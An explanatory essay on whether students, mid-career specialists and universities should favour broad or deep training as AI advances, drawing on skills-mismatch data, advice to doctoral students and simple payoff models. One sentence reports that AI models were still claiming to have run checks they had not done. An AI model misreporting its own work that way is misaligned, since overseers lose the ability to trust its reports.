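Parts of her job already look vulnerable, though. Anyone can photograph an old book in an afternoon, and AI can draft a memo. Interviewing people and earning a minister's trust should last longer, but a physics doctorate does little to teach either. There may also be few such jobs. An interview with MIT's Simon Johnson (2026) was headlined "Nobody needs as many white-collar workers as they used to". Johnson also didn't recommend breadth to everyone. One of his daughters is interested in laboratory science, which he thinks AI is unlikely to take over because it needs human judgement.

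### Specialists whom firms struggle to find

Ed Yardeni, an economist who follows financial markets, believes that companies are rapidly replacing generalists with specialists. As Ma reports, he points to a surge in job openings in professional and business services, with the most at companies of one to nine employees. Hiring stayed muted, which Yardeni attributes to a shortage of people with the specialised skills that AI adoption requires. He also notes that 75 per cent of technology job advertisements asked for AI fluency in June 2026, up from about 27 per cent a year earlier.

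Neither fact is strong evidence for depth. Firms may leave openings unfilled because they are in no hurry or can't afford the people they want. AI fluency is useful in almost every technical job, so it is closer to a broad skill than to a technique learned for a thesis.

*The Skills Mismatch Economy* (Bradlow, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) offers more systematic evidence. Its index, a joint project of the Wharton business school and the consultancy Accenture, compares the skills that American workers list in online profiles with those that employers request in advertisements, using more than 150 million profiles and 100 million advertisements since 2022. A skill is in surplus if the share of workers who list it exceeds the share of advertisements that request it, and in shortage if the reverse is true. If 60 per cent of laboratory workers listed communication and 30 per cent of advertisements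 requested it, for example, the surplus would be 30 points, before an adjustment for how common the skill is nationally. Leadership, communication, teamwork and problem solving were in surplus, while technical depth and scientific methods were in short supply.

The index measures the skills that people claim and advertisements mention. An employer who takes teamwork for granted may not ask for it, and a chemist may not list chemistry. More importantly, the skills in short supply include "analytical precision" and scientific methods, which are close to the rigour a doctorate teaches. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against vague claims of general ability than against rigorous general training. The pay difference associated with strategic analysis also varied by job. Advertisements that mentioned it offered over $10,000 less for validation leads, who oversee the testing of products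 and processes, but nearly $8,000 more for sales representatives.

David Deming, whose work with Noray measured how fast job skills change, makes a simpler argument for depth in the Kenan Institute's *Q&A with David Deming*. He describes AI as a teammate that is good at everything "but truly expert in nothing", so he argues that its human partner should be the expert in something. That description no longer fits AI in theoretical physics, where GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 specialist calculations.

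A better argument for depth is that AI still makes errors that take an expert to catch, as when Matthew Schwartz noticed the misapplied formula in Claude's work. How much firms will pay for people who can catch such errors depends on how much a mistake costs them. *From Model Design to Organizational Design (2025)* uses a map by Vasant Dhar that plots how accurate a machine can be against the cost of its errors. Above a certain line, people won't accept a decision made by a machine alone. A specialist in reactor safety works above that line, while the premium for narrow, routine expertise in low-risk work tends to shrink.

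### The warning to doctoral students

*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, November 2026) is a reply to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who had warned doctoral students that AI would disrupt their careers. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the originators of diffusion models, the method behind many AI image generators. He had made his case at length in a 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, in which he expected machines to be capable of researchers' intellectual work in roughly two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030.

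A conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student expected human-level AI within about three years, but still planned to finish the PhD, do a postdoc and then look at faculty posts. Sohl-Dickstein advised students to make their plans match their stated beliefs, though he didn't tell them to drop out. He said they should avoid spending two years on a project that AI could do in three days if they waited, and should work on focused projects in fairly large teams. Because some risk is unavoidable, he also advised them to pursue what they most wanted rather than the path that looked safest.

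He expects the most capable few per cent in any line of work to be in enormous demand for a while, before demand for them drops to almost nothing. If he is right, timing matters more than the choice between breadth and depth. If demand were high from 2026 to 2031, for example, a postdoc would benefit for the whole period, while a student who started in 2026 and finished in 2032 would miss it.

Chu answers that a doctorate prepares people to produce, apply and curate knowledge over a lifetime, and that no set of finished tasks can replace those people. Many proposals for managing AI rely on human supervisors. If nobody keeps up with the research frontier, supervisors won't be able to correct AI's mistakes or its poor decisions about which direction research should take. He therefore expects governments and companies to highly value trustworthy experts with deep knowledge.

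He argues more convincingly that society needs specialists than that it will pay for them. Everyone benefits if somebody understands fusion physics well enough to overrule a machine, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others. The mathematicians who checked AI-written proofs without pay were already doing this kind of work.

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), Phillip Isola, who supervises doctoral students in AI at MIT, thinks becoming an expert will take nearly as long as it always has, because the human brain limits how fast people learn. If he is right, deep experts will stay scarce, though scarcity raises pay only if there is demand for them. He also argues that a doctorate suits uncertain times because a student's job is to seek the frontier, and she can change direction when it moves. Changing direction is easier for his own students than for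 someone who has spent three years building one detector.

The historian Ada Palmer sees a poor job market as a reason to enrol. *There Has Never Been a Better Time to Start a Ph.D* (Palmer, 2025) calls this a "dire moment to enter the work force" and a perfect one to spend four to seven years gaining rare skills. Suppose a graduate could earn $70,000 in a job or $35,000 as a doctoral student. If she is sure of the job, each year of study costs her $35,000. If weak hiring gives her only a 60 per cent chance of it and she would otherwise earn nothing, the expected cost falls to $7,000. Enrolling is a good bet only if the market is better when she graduates, and Sohl-Dickstein expects it to be worse.

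### Andrews's three cases

In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, a note for his doctoral students at MIT, the econometrician Isaiah Andrews (2026) considers three cases instead of forecasting. AI might do all intellectual tasks better than people. It might become excellent at what it currently does fairly well, such as coding, writing and proofs, but stay below good human performance elsewhere. Or it might level off modestly above its April 2026 level. Andrews found levelling off implausible given the pace of progress and investment, and later advances have made it less plausible still.

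If AI does everything better, he argues, no skill earns much, so this possibility shouldn't influence which skills a student builds. It may be a reason to stop studying and earn as much as possible now. But someone who keeps investing in skills should choose them for the scenarios in which skills still pay. He expects the highest returns in those scenarios to go to scarce skills that AI is bad at.

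A small example shows the logic. The payoffs below are illustrative and measure lifetime benefit in arbitrary units.

| What happens to AI | Broad training | Deep training |
|---|---|---|
| It does all intellectual work better than people | 0 | 0 |
| It improves but stays weak at choosing problems | 10 | 6 |
| It improves but stays weak at catching subtle errors | 6 | 10 |
| It levels off | 8 | 8 |

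Let p be the chance that AI improves but stays weak somewhere, and let q be the chance that, if so, the weakness is in choosing problems. The expected payoff of broad training minus that of deep training is

p × (8q − 4)

Broad training is the better choice if q is above one half, and deep training if q is below it, whatever the chance of full automation. If q is 0.6, a student who gives full automation a 20 per cent chance and levelling off another 20 per cent expects 6.64 from breadth and 6.16 from depth. A student who puts those chances at 70 and 10 per cent expects 2.48 and 2.32. Both should choose breadth, but the first gains 0.48 by doing so and the second only 0.16.

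Full automation does affect whether to study at all. Suppose a job taken now is worth 3 in every case, because the worker earns her money before AI catches up. Then the first student should still study, and the second should take the job.

AI's record in 2026 doesn't settle the value of q. Andrews thinks models are mostly poor at taste, judgement and selecting problems, and Chandra and colleagues had the same impression in physics. That weakness favours breadth. But models were also still reporting checks they had not done, which favours depth. They are improving on both counts, and catching errors in a self-contained calculation is probably easier to automate than choosing problems. Choosing problems well also takes more than breadth. Andrews wants his students, who mostly develop statistical methods, to attend at least one lunch talk and one seminar on applied research every week from their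 third year, so that they learn which problems researchers have now rather than the ones discussed in old papers.

### What the example leaves out

The tidy separation between whether to study and what to study depends on broad and deep training costing the same. A student pays for her training in every case, including the one where it turns out to be worthless. Suppose depth takes longer and costs one extra unit. Breadth's advantage becomes

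p × (8q − 4) + 1

If q is 0.2, meaning AI will probably stay weak at catching errors, depth is still the better bet when p is 0.6. When p is 0.3, breadth is better because the student is less likely to recover the extra cost of the longer training. Fear of full automation is then a reason to choose the shorter training. The earnings students give up are large enough for this to matter.

The better bet also depends on what other people choose. If every student reads that AI is bad at choosing problems and trains for breadth, people who choose problems well will no longer be scarce, and the 10 in the table will shrink.

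The example also treats breadth and depth as alternatives, whereas *From Model Design to Organizational Design* recommends a "T-shape", meaning broad ability plus deep knowledge of one area. If splitting the effort averaged the payoffs, a T-shaped person would get 8 whichever weakness AI kept, which a cautious student might prefer to a gamble between 10 and 6. But the payoffs may not average out. Someone who knows half of what Schwartz knows about particle physics would probably have missed his error. On the other hand, deep knowledge of a field may make a person good at choosing problems in it, in which case a T-shaped person would get more than 8.

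### General education as insurance

A student who chooses wrongly can sometimes retrain. Suppose a broadly trained person can acquire depth later at a cost of 2, while a specialist can acquire breadth at a cost of 5. If AI stays weak at catching errors, the generalist retrains and ends up with 8 instead of 6. If AI stays weak at choosing problems, the specialist keeps her 6, because retraining would leave her with 5. Breadth is now the better choice whenever q exceeds one third. Ichida (2011) makes the general point in *A Model of Multi-Dimensional Human Capital Investment* that general skills have an option value when people can't buy insurance against changing prices.

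Gould, Moav and Weinberg (2002), in *Skill obsolescence and wage inequality within education groups*, apply the idea to technical change. New technology makes skills tied to the old technology obsolete, and workers can't predict whose skills will be affected. General education loses less of its value. Suppose a worker trained on one technology earns 120 if it survives and 60 if it doesn't, with equal chances, while an educated worker earns 90 in either case. Both earn 90 on average. But if losing half her income would hurt the first worker as much as doubling it would please her, she values her uncertain income the same as a certain income of about 85, the square root of 120 × 60. If technology becomes more turbulent and the outcomes move to 140 and 40, that value falls to about 75, so education becomes more attractive even though both workers still earn 90 on average.

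Gould and colleagues call this a "precautionary" demand for education and found evidence of it. They also found that rising randomness was the main source of growing inequality among less educated workers, while more predictable factors played a larger role among educated workers.

They compare people with more and less schooling, so they count a narrow doctorate as general education. This kind of insurance also works best when fields decline at different times, so that a person can move from a declining field to a healthy one. If AI takes over technical work in most fields within a few years, there may be no better field to move to. Nobody working in this framework considered a technology that could do much of what general education teaches.

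### A student choosing a doctorate

A student has the most freedom to choose but the least protection if she chooses badly, because she has only one career. She can do little about q, but she can avoid choices that are worthwhile only if AI stops improving, such as a thesis that is valuable only for running one kind of simulation. Learning a field in which errors have serious consequences and are hard to see, and working on more than one kind of problem within it, would give her some benefit in both of the middle rows of the table.

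In *Letter to a PhD student*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left a permanent research post at 35, encourages students who have nearly finished to complete the degree. They may not use their techniques for thirty years, but he thinks mastering them changes how a person thinks. This is close to the old belief that Latin trains the mind, which Thorndike's experiments undermined, so it is a weak reason to start a doctorate. Bessis's more useful observation is that in pure mathematics, knowing two small areas that turn out to be relevant to each other can give someone a career-long monopoly. AI can search for such connections too, so the monopoly may not last as long as it used to.

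Whatever she studies, she will have to use AI well. Andrews argues that employers and journals set their standards by what everyone else can produce, so a researcher who ignores AI is worse off than if nobody had it.

### A mid-career specialist

A 45-year-old who has spent twenty years on semiconductors already has depth, so she only needs to decide what to add to it. Catalini and colleagues advise experts to use cheap AI experiments to move into adjacent fields when automation has taken over much of the work in their own. This suits her better than starting again in a distant field, where much of her knowledge and her feel for which results are wrong would no longer apply.

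A worker's age limits which skills are worth learning. If retraining costs a year's income and raises her pay by 10 per cent, she needs ten years to recover the cost, so it makes financial sense at 45 but not at 60. *Expertise at Work (2024)* found that when vocational courses replaced older skills with new ones, newly trained workers earned up to 5.5 per cent more in occupations exposed to technology, while the pay of the oldest workers already in those occupations fell.

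The choice also depends on the kind of promotion she wants. *AI rewards generalists who can build new skills* distinguishes managers, who rise by combining many streams of work, from technical experts, who rise by knowing one niche in depth. As AI does the parts of a job that are easiest to check, managers can take on broader roles. A specialist who would dislike managing people might do better to deepen her expertise in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

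### A university designing its courses

Unlike a student, a university can spread its bets. If it trains half its doctoral students broadly and half deeply, some will have the right skills whichever kind of work AI remains weak at, but the others won't.

Universities are getting contradictory advice. Bradlow and colleagues suggest that business schools move away from generalist courses towards scarce skills that lead directly to jobs. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that nobody knows which specific skills employers will want, so higher education should return to fundamentals and make students adaptable. The first approach may train students in skills that employers advertised for last year but no longer want. The second depends on universities being able to teach adaptability, and there is little evidence that they can.

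Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence*, describes a mistake that a university could make whether it favours breadth or depth. AI makes some skills easier to teach, and these may be the skills employers will soon pay less for because of AI. Suppose an hour of teaching adds one unit of skill, worth 1, in either programming or persistence. AI tutors then raise the gain in programming to 1.5 units an hour, so a university that looks only at how much students learn shifts hours towards programming. But AI also halves what employers pay for each unit of programming skill, so the hour is worth only 0.75 and the university should have shifted hours towards persistence. In Peterson's model, this mismatch grows as AI spreads.

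His evidence that the two effects go together is preliminary. Twenty educators each rated eight skills by how much AI would help to teach them, and Peterson compared their ratings with a language model's ranking of which skills AI would replace at work over the next five to ten years. Across 90 skills the rank correlation was 0.377. If there were no ties, two skills picked at random would come in the same order on both lists about 69 per cent of the time. The average skill had fewer than two ratings, and the automation ranking is itself a forecast by AI. However, skills with clear procedures and checkable answers scored high on both lists, as one would expect.

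Peterson adds that students build persistence by struggling with hard problems, so they may lose it if a school uses AI to remove the struggle, and the school may not notice because nobody measures persistence. He also describes "substitution traps", in which schools train people to the middling level of skill most exposed to automation. In programming, that level might be above the basic literacy everyone needs but below the mastery needed to correct a machine.

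A doctoral programme that rewards students for the number of papers they publish makes the same mistake, because it teaches them to do what AI does easily. It could instead test whether they can find the errors in an AI-written paper, or defend their choice of problem to physicists from another field.
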